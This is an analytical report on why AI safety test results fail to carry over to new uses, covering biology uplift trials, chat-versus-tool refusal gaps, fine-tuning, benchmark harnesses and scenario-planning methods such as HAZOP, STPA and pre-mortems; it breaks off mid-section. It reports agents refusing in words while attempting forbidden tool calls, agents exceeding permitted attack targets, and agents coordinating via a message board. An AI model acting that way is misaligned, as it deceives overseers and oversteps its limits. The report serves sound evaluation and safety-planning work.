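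Changing the wording or format of a test question can also make a model look better. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) followed up a report that AI models underestimated how urgently patients needed care. Across five models, 63.6% of answers were right in a restrictive exam format, compared with 70.1% when the questions read more like a patient's. The study involved no patients and tested only wording and format, but it does show that the exam format made the models look worse than they would in ordinary conversation.

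### From written biology to the laboratory

Whether a misleading test is too reassuring or too alarming also depends on what the company wants to claim. When people get less out of a model than it can do by itself, testing the model alone is too reassuring about whether patients will get the right diagnosis, and too alarming about whether novices could make a pathogen.

Both gaps appear in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports average scores on one virology test of 22%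 for experts, 28% for novices with models, and 55–61% for the latest models on their own. The novice study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group with the internet and a group that also had the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on safe tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

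So few people finished that this comparison is not very informative. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all five tasks in the study and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, well over a doubling. Other results suggest a small benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

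The benefit therefore looks much smaller in the laboratory than on written problems, and the two intervals do not quite overlap. This comparison is weaker evidence about transfer than the Oxford trial, because the two biology studies used different people, tasks and measures of success.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and finds that frequent bad advice from the models, not just a lack of hands-on skill, contributed to the novices' failures. In one task, people had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list before assembling them, which is desk work that a model should be good at. Of the 60 people with models who got that far, 56 had seemed to choose correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded,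 which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Written tests seem more useful for ruling out that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is. If laboratory work is harder than answering questions, a model that fails the questions is unlikely to help much in the laboratory. This holds only if the questions cover the help people would want. In the laboratory trial, 60% of participants with access to models sent them pictures, and a text-only test would miss any help a model gives by looking at a picture of a failed experiment.

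### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A chat model that refuses a request has usually prevented any harm its answer could do, but a model with tools can refuse in words and still act. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4o. After people reworded the requests, the agent attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that GPT-4o had refused in conversation.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in October, in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave 384 harmful requests concerning finance, healthcare, education and law to five openly available models, once in conversation and once with tools. They then counted how many of the requests a model had refused in conversation led to an unsafe tool call.

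| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in conversation, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe tool call, a difference that the chat results would not have predicted. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model made tool calls on only 11% of these requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

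Some of the gap may come from the wording, which changed along with the setting because the requests with tools named the tools to use. Cartagena and Teixeira had checked for this in an earlier study, described below, by stating only the goal in half of their requests. Naming the tool made a significant difference for only one of their six models.

Gupta and colleagues also compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and found a signal associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available. In all five, a weak signal helped predict unsafe calls. Given one safe and one unsafe case, the signal's strength correctly identified the unsafe one 76–86% of the time. But when the researchers restored the signal to its level in conversation, most models still made most of their unsafe calls. Where this did reduce unsafe calls,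 it was mainly because the model stopped using tools at all. A weaker tendency to refuse is therefore only part of the explanation.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs with simulated tools. They found that a model can refuse in writing and still attempt a forbidden action in the same run. When the standing instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and attempted a forbidden action in 211 of those runs (79%). For Claude the figure was 7%. Because the study compared words and actions within the same run, its figures do not measure how behavior changes when a model moves from chat to tools.

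The standing instructions, which customers usually write themselves, made a large difference. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden actions in 31% of runs. This rose to 73% when the instructions told it to check that each action was authorised, and fell to 16% when they encouraged it to use tools. The same encouragement raised DeepSeek V3.2's rate from 21% to 50%. This was because it used its tools less, for reasons nobody has explained, and not because it had become better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones.

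This study mostly tested manipulative requests, and it counted any attempt to read sensitive data as forbidden, even though another safeguard might have blocked it. Its percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. They are better evidence that testers need to record what a model does as well as what it writes.

### Customised models

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples to suit a particular job. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that companies can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training this way, even when the examples are harmless. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning rewards the model for answering, since the new examples contain hardly any refusals.

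Later work has confirmed the problem and found that it is hard to measure. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety as established and examine how reliably tests detect it. They found surprising variation in the results after changes to the fine-tuning set-up that seemed not to matter. A single test might therefore make a customised model look safer or less safe than it is. In October 2026, *Safety Offset Learning* again examined how benign fine-tuning makes models misbehave.

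The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues stays valid until the developer has done a set amount of further training. If small differences in the set-up can change the result, the amount of training is a poor guide to whether the old tests still apply. The sketch concerned the developer's own training, and a customer's fine-tuning is even harder for the developer to track.

The effects of safety training may not carry over to a different use either. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on refusals alone and checked whether the models' decisions about using tools also changed. The training partly affected those decisions, and the effect differed between models.

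### One model, two scores

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It measures ability rather than safety, but an inability argument depends on this kind of measurement.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. For the lower score, the testers used the same standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game) that they use for every developer's models. It keeps only the notes a model chooses to write, so the model lost much of its earlier reasoning. For the higher score, they used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long.

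The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort. At the "high" level, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. With those features it scored 96.7% even at the lowest level, so the harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an older model in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two features. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

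Both Astra scores are valid. The one from the standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and the other better reflects how OpenAI's customers use the model. Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Many reports, including one by The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra's lead was 55 points instead of 92. A safety team could make a more dangerous mistake by measuring a model in a plain harness, finding it below a threshold, and then selling it with better memory.

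The software around a model, called scaffolding, does not always matter so much. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffolding. He registered his plan beforehand and scored 60,112 answers. Two kinds of scaffolding each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. That kind splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers.

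Much of that drop seems to come from the test itself. When the scaffolding split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the choices, so the copies answered an open question instead. Gringras found that this change alone raised or lowered scores by about 5 to 20 points. He also scored the two formats by different methods, so the models' behaviour may have changed less than their scores did.

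The effects differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the same questions about flattery, the third kind of scaffolding made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras used Opus to help build the experiment, which might have affected Opus's performance, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model.

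### Sizes and directions

The last column of the table shows how someone would go wrong by relying on the earlier result after the use had changed.

| Change of use | Earlier result | Later result | Earlier result was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone to a person using it, medical cases | 94.9% identified | Under 34.5% identified | Too reassuring |
| Exam-style to patient-style questions, medical urgency | 63.6% correct | 70.1% correct | Too alarming |
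| Written problems to laboratory tasks, biology | Novices 4.16 times as accurate with models | About 1.42 times as likely to succeed | Probably too alarming |
| Chat to tools | Model refused | 10–52% led to unsafe calls | Too reassuring |
| Original to fine-tuned model | Original level of safety | Often lower, by varying amounts | Often too reassuring |
| Direct questions to split-up questions, flattery | Each model's direct score | From 16.8 points lower to 18.8 higher | Different for each model |
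| Standard harness to developer's features, Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Too reassuring about what the model cannot do |
| The same change, GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Too reassuring about what the model cannot do |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked by size, and a company couldn't correct a new result by applying an average of them. The table probably also exaggerates how badly results carry over, because a large gap makes a more interesting paper than a small one. This makes Gringras's two near-zero averages valuable.

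These experiments leave out several important changes of use. None of the experimenters ran thousands of agents at once or left an agent working by itself for weeks, the kind of use in which OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble. The agents that Gupta and colleagues tested had no memory or planning software, and Cartagena and Teixeira stopped theirs after ten turns. The people in the biology trial had volunteered for harmless work and had no reason to hide what they were doing. The studies are also too small to reveal very rare failures.

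Most of the experiments also changed one thing at a time, whereas a customer may fine-tune a model, give it tools and rewrite its instructions in the same week. The combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. Command R made few unsafe calls because it made few calls of any kind on harmful requests. If a customer trained it to use its tools more readily, it might make calls on half of the harmful requests instead of 11%. If the same share of those calls were unsafe, its rate of unsafe calls would rise more than fourfold, and neither the original test nor a chat test of the customised model would have revealed this risk.

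### The next model

The results of even a well-run experiment may not hold for the next version of a model. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and little more than a year later newer models no longer made some of the mistakes that had hindered participants. The trial is still good evidence about the models it used, but a company could not cite it to show that a model released today gives novices little help.

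New models can also look safer than older ones. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI puts around its products, and Astra never did.

That is a striking improvement, but the developer, OpenAI, measured it with its own test, which it modelled on a failure it already knew about. The two models might rank differently on a test built around a different temptation. A model that scores zero could also still fail in rare cases, which matters when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

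## How can planners choose scenarios beyond the one they expect?

Experiments on how test results carry over to a new use cover only the changes that somebody thought to try. A company planning a release has to list the possible changes itself, and its experts will mostly name the ones they already worry about. Planners and safety engineers have several procedures for finding other scenarios. The starting point may be the plan's own assumptions, the abilities an organisation might need, simulated futures, the parts of a system, or an imagined failure.

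### Questioning the plan's assumptions

Researchers at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been planning for a single most likely future projected from current trends, which worked tolerably while the Soviet Union lasted. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set out a five-step method that starts instead from the existing plan's assumptions, which planners can identify.

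1. List the assumptions, meaning any claim about the future on which the plan rests. Planners have to infer the unwritten ones by asking what the world would have to be like for each part of the plan to make sense.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. If a load-bearing assumption fails, the plan has to change in a major way. A vulnerable one could fail through some plausible event within the planning period.
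3. Set signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which usually make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the last two steps with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

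The RAND team tried the method on a draft of the Army's future doctrine. The team and the draft's writers agreed on 23 assumptions it relied on, eight of them unwritten. To find events that could break these assumptions, the team asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing how the Army now fought. From these questions, the team learned what the experts thought might change. The team then took four vulnerable assumptions to a three-day workshop. One of them, which the draft never stated, was that American long-range weapons would stay effective. Participants worked out how the Army should respond if each assumption failed.

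The company in the invented pathogen example could do the same with a planning period of one year. It would discard some assumptions quickly. For instance, the test participants all came from one country, but the argument would hardly change if they hadn't. The argument does depend on pathogens remaining as hard to grow as they are now, but that is unlikely to change within a year. At least three assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable:

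| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no tools | A customer's software starts acting on the model's answers | Block tool connections in the standard product | Test a version with tools; build a way to cut off one tool |
| Conversations are short | More than one conversation in 1,000 lasts over a week | End conversations after a few days | Run a six-week trial |
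| A pathogen test is a good guide to other weapons | Reviewers find repeated requests about explosives or poisons | Remove material on those weapons from the training data | Have specialists write separate tests |

An article in TIME disputes the third assumption, arguing that a test for pandemic viruses is a poor guide to other weapons because making explosives or sarin takes quite different technical steps. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional weapons as about equally important and to hire experts in terrorism.

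The company can't do everything in the table at once, so it has to decide what can wait. Dewar and colleagues ask whether a warning will come and, if so, whether it will leave enough time to act. Suppose a test with tools takes three months, and a customer can connect an ordering system in an afternoon. The signpost would come too late, so the company should start the test now. Suspending an account takes only minutes, so it can wait for the signpost, as long as someone has already built the means to do it.

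Good signposts are hard to design. A customer who passes the model's answers to other software may look just like a person typing. Staff also have to know what a signpost means. The notes that OpenAI's agents left one another on a message board in May 2026 would have been a good signpost for the assumption that each agent worked alone, but the company's incident leaders did not yet understand the board's significance.

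The best success story comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. One threat to the project was that European countries might drop their informal 35% limit on the Soviet share of their gas market. Shell's planners imagined a reforming Soviet government and listed people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev. They also hedged, for example by cutting the platform's cost and refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, Shell could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. Dewar and colleagues take this account from Peter Schwartz, who was not a neutral source because he had run scenario planning at Shell.

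Dewar reports that a typical application reveals at least one or two hidden assumptions that the plan depends on and that could fail. In late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to think about a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished. Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented. The 1993 manual accepts that nothing can prove in the short term that such a method works. It proposes judging the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because they might also find a useless procedure reassuring.

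### Planning for abilities

Capabilities-based planning starts from what an organisation needs to be able to do. Davis defines it in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. He contrasts it with building forces around one detailed war scenario.

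Planners first list possible conflicts. Davis gives 15, from a North Korean invasion of South Korea to an attack on Latin American drug lords. The list serves only to help planners imagine more possibilities, because it leaves out details such as warning time and the quality of allies. Planners then look for difficult tasks that recur across the list, such as stopping an invading army quickly. They propose ways to do each task and test each proposal under many combinations of circumstances.

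Davis sets the defenders a goal of stopping the invading army within 100 kilometres using only air and missile attacks. He varies the army's speed, how many vehicles they must destroy to stop it, how long they need to get past its air defences, how many aircraft they have, and how much damage each aircraft does. The defenders meet the goal if, for instance, the army advances 35 kilometres a day and stops after losing 1,000 vehicles, and they get past its air defences within a day and have at least 100 aircraft that each destroy four vehicles a day. They do badly if the army is fast or its air defences hold out for long. The planner then knows the conditions under which the force succeeds or fails, which is more useful than knowing that it passes one standard scenario.

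An AI company could aim to stop any agent within 30 minutes, whatever the agent is doing. It could practise this with one agent and with 10,000, at noon and at three in the morning, and with staff who have just dealt with five false alarms. Planners in the nuclear industry's FLEX programme similarly prepare to cool a reactor without first deciding what will cut off the power.

Critics usually object that this method can justify buying almost any weapon, because planners don't have to name the enemy it would be used against. CSIS's *Bad Idea* reports the complaint that the Pentagon used the method to justify big, expensive programmes. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) objects that planners stopped studying real opponents, including their geography and strategy, and concentrated on technology.

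Davis tried to prevent this by ruling out a "blank-check policy" and making planners compare costs. In his invented scorecard, a package of small bombs earns the same overall score as an extra squadron of F-22 fighters, but the bombs cost $50 million and the squadron costs $600 million. A scorecard is only a partial defence, since a service that wants the fighters can argue that they deserve a higher score.

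Critics and defenders of capabilities-based planning may disagree less than they seem to. National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) says the older approach's main fault was its reliance on single scenarios, not its use of threats. Fitzsimmons, in *Whither Capabilities-based Planning?*, finds that moving away from one dominant threat was new to the Pentagon, but treating weapons as a means of reducing risk came from older mission analysis. CSIS calls the dispute largely false, which seems right because Davis himself begins with a list that names particular countries. The Pentagon still moved back towards tying purchases to a present or near danger, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?*. For an AI company, the sensible version of the method keeps the pathogen threat model as one entry on a longer list.

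### Comparing choices across many futures

Planners who use robust decision making take a possible decision and search for futures in which it would turn out badly, instead of trying to agree on a forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts build a computer model of the problem and run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of uncertain conditions. They then revise the options that fail and run them again.

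Planners often compare the results by regret, which is the difference between the loss from an option and the loss from the best option available in the same future. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Robust decision making is a more flexible method in which planners generally look for options that do reasonably well across most plausible futures.

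Suppose the pathogen company has three packages of safeguards. Package A is a strong filter for pathogen questions, B puts strict limits on tools and long sessions, and C combines a weaker filter with monitoring of whole accounts. The company doesn't know which of three uses will dominate next year. The table shows the loss for each package under each use, with the regret in brackets. Losses are in arbitrary units that include both harm and the blocking of honest customers.

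| Package | Short chats | Month-long agents | Screening DNA orders | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (0) | 9 (7) | 8 (4) | 7 |
| B | 7 (6) | 2 (0) | 6 (2) | 6 |
| C | 3 (2) | 4 (2) | 4 (0) | 2 |

C is the robust choice because it is never more than 2 units worse than the best package. A company that planned only for short chats would choose A, and one that planned only for agents would choose B.

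Regret takes no account of how likely each use is, which matters if the company has good reason to expect one of them. Let p be the probability that short chats will dominate, and suppose the other two uses are equally likely. The expected losses are then:

A: p + 8.5(1 − p)

C: 3p + 4(1 − p)

If the other two uses are equally likely, A has a lower expected loss than C when p, the probability that short chats will dominate, is greater than 9/13, or about 69%. (B never does better than C on these assumptions.) If the company is 90% sure that customers will stick to short chats, and has evidence for that confidence, planning for short chats is right and C wastes money. If it is only 60% sure, A is the wrong choice, even though short chats are still the most likely use.

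Analysts can't read through the results of thousands of simulated futures, so they use a technique called scenario discovery. A computer searches for a few simple conditions that describe most of the futures in which an option fails. Analysts judge the description by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that fit it, and its density, which is the share of futures fitting it that are failures.

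For example, suppose package C fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. The computer finds 180 futures in which agents run for more than a week and can also spend money, and C fails in 150 of them. This description has 75% coverage, because it includes 150 of the 200 failures, and 83% density, because C fails in 150 of its 180 futures. Adding the condition that no person approves purchases might leave 90 futures with 88 failures, which would raise density to 98% but lower coverage to 44%. The broader description is a better guide to what the company should worry about because it includes more of the failures, while the narrower one is a better trigger for an emergency measure because it would cause fewer false alarms.

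Planners have used these methods mostly in water and climate policy. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes a study that looked for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. In southern California, RAND analysts worked with a water agency and found that its long-term plan was vulnerable mainly to a combination of three things, each an obvious worry by itself: lower rainfall, a larger than expected drop in water imports because of climate change, and less rain soaking into the ground.

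The water agency had records and physical models to start from. An AI company has much less, and running a model full of guesses ten thousand times doesn't produce ten thousand pieces of evidence. A computer also can't vary a condition that nobody put into the model. A choice is robust only across the futures on the list, so adding a future can change which choice is robust. Suppose someone thinks of a fourth use, in which A, B and C would lose 3, 5 and 12 units. C's largest regret rises to 9, and B, whose largest regret is 6, becomes the robust choice.

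### Going through the system part by part

Safety engineers search for missing scenarios by working through a system in a fixed order. In the 1960s, engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed one such method, the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes one part of a plant, states how it is supposed to work, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than". For a pipe that carries cooling water, the team asks about no flow, too much flow, reverse flow, and a liquid other than water. The team then discusses what could cause each deviation, what would follow, and whether anyone would notice. The routine is tedious, but it makes people think about parts they would otherwise skip.

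A team could apply the same technique to how people use a product. The intended use of the chat model might be a person asking a few questions in an afternoon and reading the answers.

| Guide word | Deviation from the intended use | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | The conversation lasts six weeks | Do the safeguards weaken? |
| More | A thousand copies work at once | Can they communicate? |
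| Other than | A firm uses the model to screen DNA orders | Is the model's ignorance now a danger? |
| Elsewhere | A customer runs the model without the developer's security staff | Who would stop it? |

These questions closely match several failures from 2025 and 2026. Anyone who already knows about those failures can choose guide words that fit them, so the table illustrates the technique but doesn't test it.

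HAZOP works best when engineers can describe what each part should do. Leveson, the critic of safety cases, thinks many accidents happen although every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly. Her alternative is systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies it to AI and describes four stages:

1. Name the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards, which are conditions of the system that could lead to those losses in bad circumstances.
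2. Draw a map of who or what controls each process, including the commands they give and the information they get back.
3. For each command, consider four ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, meaning the causes that could lead to each unsafe command and so to a loss.

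In the laboratory that lets the chat model order its supplies, the loss is that people catch a dangerous disease, and the hazard is that the model can order an organism without anyone checking. One important command is the AI company's suspension of the laboratory's account. The company might never suspend the account, or might suspend it while the model is controlling a freezer full of samples. It might also suspend it after the organism has shipped, or restore it before the laboratory has fixed the problem.

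The team then asks how each of these could happen. The suspension might come late because the filter checks one message at a time, while the model places the order over 20 messages that each look harmless. Staff might file the activity under "biology questions", and the person on call might be waiting for an alert that never comes. No part has broken down in this scenario, just as the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island worked until the operators cut them back.

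Mylius finds that AI companies' published frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He argues that STPA can reveal causes that less structured methods may miss. His use of it makes this plausible but doesn't show how many of those causes a good workshop would have found.

He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in an existing service. According to Google, finding them at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging for such a small effort, though it is the company's own estimate of what would have happened. The results were more mixed when Sulaman and colleagues analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with both STPA and an older method that goes through possible component failures. Both methods found most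 types of hazard, but STPA found more software errors and the older method found more component failures, which is a reason to use two methods on an important system.

### Imagining that the plan has already failed

The simplest procedure is the pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized in a 2007 article. The project leader asks the team to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They read out their reasons in turn, and the leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Junior staff can raise doubts without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked for them.

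Klein wrote that imagining an event as already past makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. In the 1989 experiment behind this claim, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, participants gave more reasons when told an outcome was certain, but the researchers did not check whether those reasons were correct. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins compared the pre-mortem with other ways of criticising a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that it reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence is useful if the team was overconfident, but the team may still overlook the real danger.

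In 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a hypothetical major terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, describes it in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The group defined a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws. They wanted to help prevent such an attack or, if one happened anyway, to better inform the debate that followed.

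They expect the attackers to use either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and change. Casper says that a search of Hugging Face finds 15,000 models that users have retrained not to refuse requests, and that such retraining costs a few thousand dollars at most. He estimates that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. A safeguard on one company's product may therefore only send an attacker to somebody else's, and the company can't find this out by testing its own product.

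A pre-mortem is limited by the failure its organisers ask people to imagine. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram. They described using leading AI models since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and protect their security. Some uses looked innocent, such as learning to jump a motorcycle over a defensive trench. The researcher says none of these cases has yet reached the threshold for catastrophe. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise predicts that AI's effects will be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

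Planners asked to explain one terrible day could easily miss harm that builds gradually. Asking them why an armed group had become steadily deadlier over three years might reveal it. An organisation can run several pre-mortems with different endings, and at least one should involve no dramatic event.

### Would the experts have thought of it anyway?

This evidence doesn't quite show that these procedures lead people to scenarios that experts would otherwise miss. A fair test would give the same new product to two similar teams, one using the procedure and the other spending equal time in an ordinary workshop. The testers would seal both teams' lists of scenarios and compare them a few years later with what had gone wrong. Nobody appears to have done this for AI. For now, the best support comes from cases like Dewar's manufacturer, whose planners were surprised by what their own plan assumed.

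Shared blind spots are a serious problem for all five methods. One question in the Army exercise was whether the United States would face a rival military superpower. The examples given were the Soviet Union or Russia, a rearmed Japan and an emergent Brazil, but not China. The category was wide enough to include China, so an army that prepared for a rival superpower would not have been helpless. Still, everyone on the panel worked at RAND, and almost half were Army officers. Dewar and colleagues suggest that outsiders may be better at imagining how the world could change.

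Comparing two teams' lists gives a rough idea of how many scenarios both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all possible scenarios, there are 60 in total. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. But the calculation assumes that the teams search independently. If both had the same training and would never think of another 30 scenarios, 40 would remain instead of ten, and planners couldn't tell from the lists. The same problem could arise if a company followed Mylius's suggestion of having language models do more of the analysis, especially if it used one model for both lists.

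Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call one cause of such blind spots the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that one group invent and refine catastrophe scenarios while insurance specialists estimate how likely and costly each would be. The American government already asks insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a bomb in a shipping container that wrecks a port, and AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends doing the same for AI. Insurers would ask practical questions that the inventors of a scenario might not, such as who would have to close and for how long. Their probability estimates deserve less trust, because insurers have no past claims for an accident that has never happened.

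A second objection is that the list of scenarios never ends. Even ten assumptions that can each hold or fail give 1,024 combinations. When there are too many scenarios, Dewar and colleagues advise planners to drop those with the lowest risk, which they define roughly as importance multiplied by probability. They also warn against cutting the list too early. An Army planner of the 1980s might well have dropped the possibility that the Soviet threat in Europe would disappear. Planners can cut the list more safely if they group scenarios by the response they need. A hundred scenarios about runaway agents may all require the same ability to stop an agent, so a planner can keep that ability and drop most of the scenarios.

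The procedures vary widely in how much work they take, so effort is a weaker objection than it first appears. A pre-mortem takes about an hour, and a small team could list its assumptions and apply a few guide words in a week. Google's STPA pilot took two people five months of part-time work. Robust decision making takes the most work, since somebody has to build and check a model, and it makes little sense for a company that has no data on how people use its product. That company would do better to spend the time reading a sample of real sessions, where it may find uses that no planner imagined.

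## Which evaluation designs stay informative when the use changes?

A list of scenarios provides evidence only after someone tests the system against it, and customers may start using the system differently soon afterwards. Testers can prepare before release by stating the limits of each result and sampling varied uses. Some changes will appear only in real use, so someone has to keep monitoring how the system is used after release.

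### Safety cases for components

Carmakers buy chips and software from suppliers who often don't know which car their product will go into. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a procedure for this called the Safety Element out of Context. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the rest of the car, such as how quickly another system will take over if the chip fails, and develops the part against those assumptions. The carmaker then checks each assumption against the actual car. If one is false, somebody has to change the part or the car, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

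Railways do something similar under the European standard EN 50129. The maker of signalling equipment can write a general safety case for the product, and the railway writes a further one for each installation. The general case includes safety-related application conditions, which are rules for whoever installs, operates or maintains the equipment. For a device that counts train wheels, one rule might be that staff must check that the track is empty before resetting it.

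In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposed that AI developers supply component safety cases. Each would state the conditions of use and describe the known ways the model can fail or be attacked, with some estimate of how often this happens. It would also include test results that customers could use to judge how capable an opponent their own safeguards might face. The results would apply to one identified version and configuration of the model.

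An argument that the model is truly unable to cause harm would help the customer most, because it assumes nothing about oversight and so holds wherever the model is used. According to the proposal, such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. An argument that a model is safe everywhere because it is well aligned would help in the same way, but the team knew of none.

Component cases protect against a customer unknowingly breaking an assumption. They fail when nobody checks the conditions, or when the supplier changes the part. Lee and colleagues point out that a company using someone else's model may get an update without notice, so it can't freeze the system it tested. The invented firm RobotCorp dealt with this by revoking its coding agent's permission to add code after any update, even from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, until staff had revalidated the agent. That only works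 if the firm finds out about the update. A supplier can also make almost any product look safe by attaching conditions that few customers could meet.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

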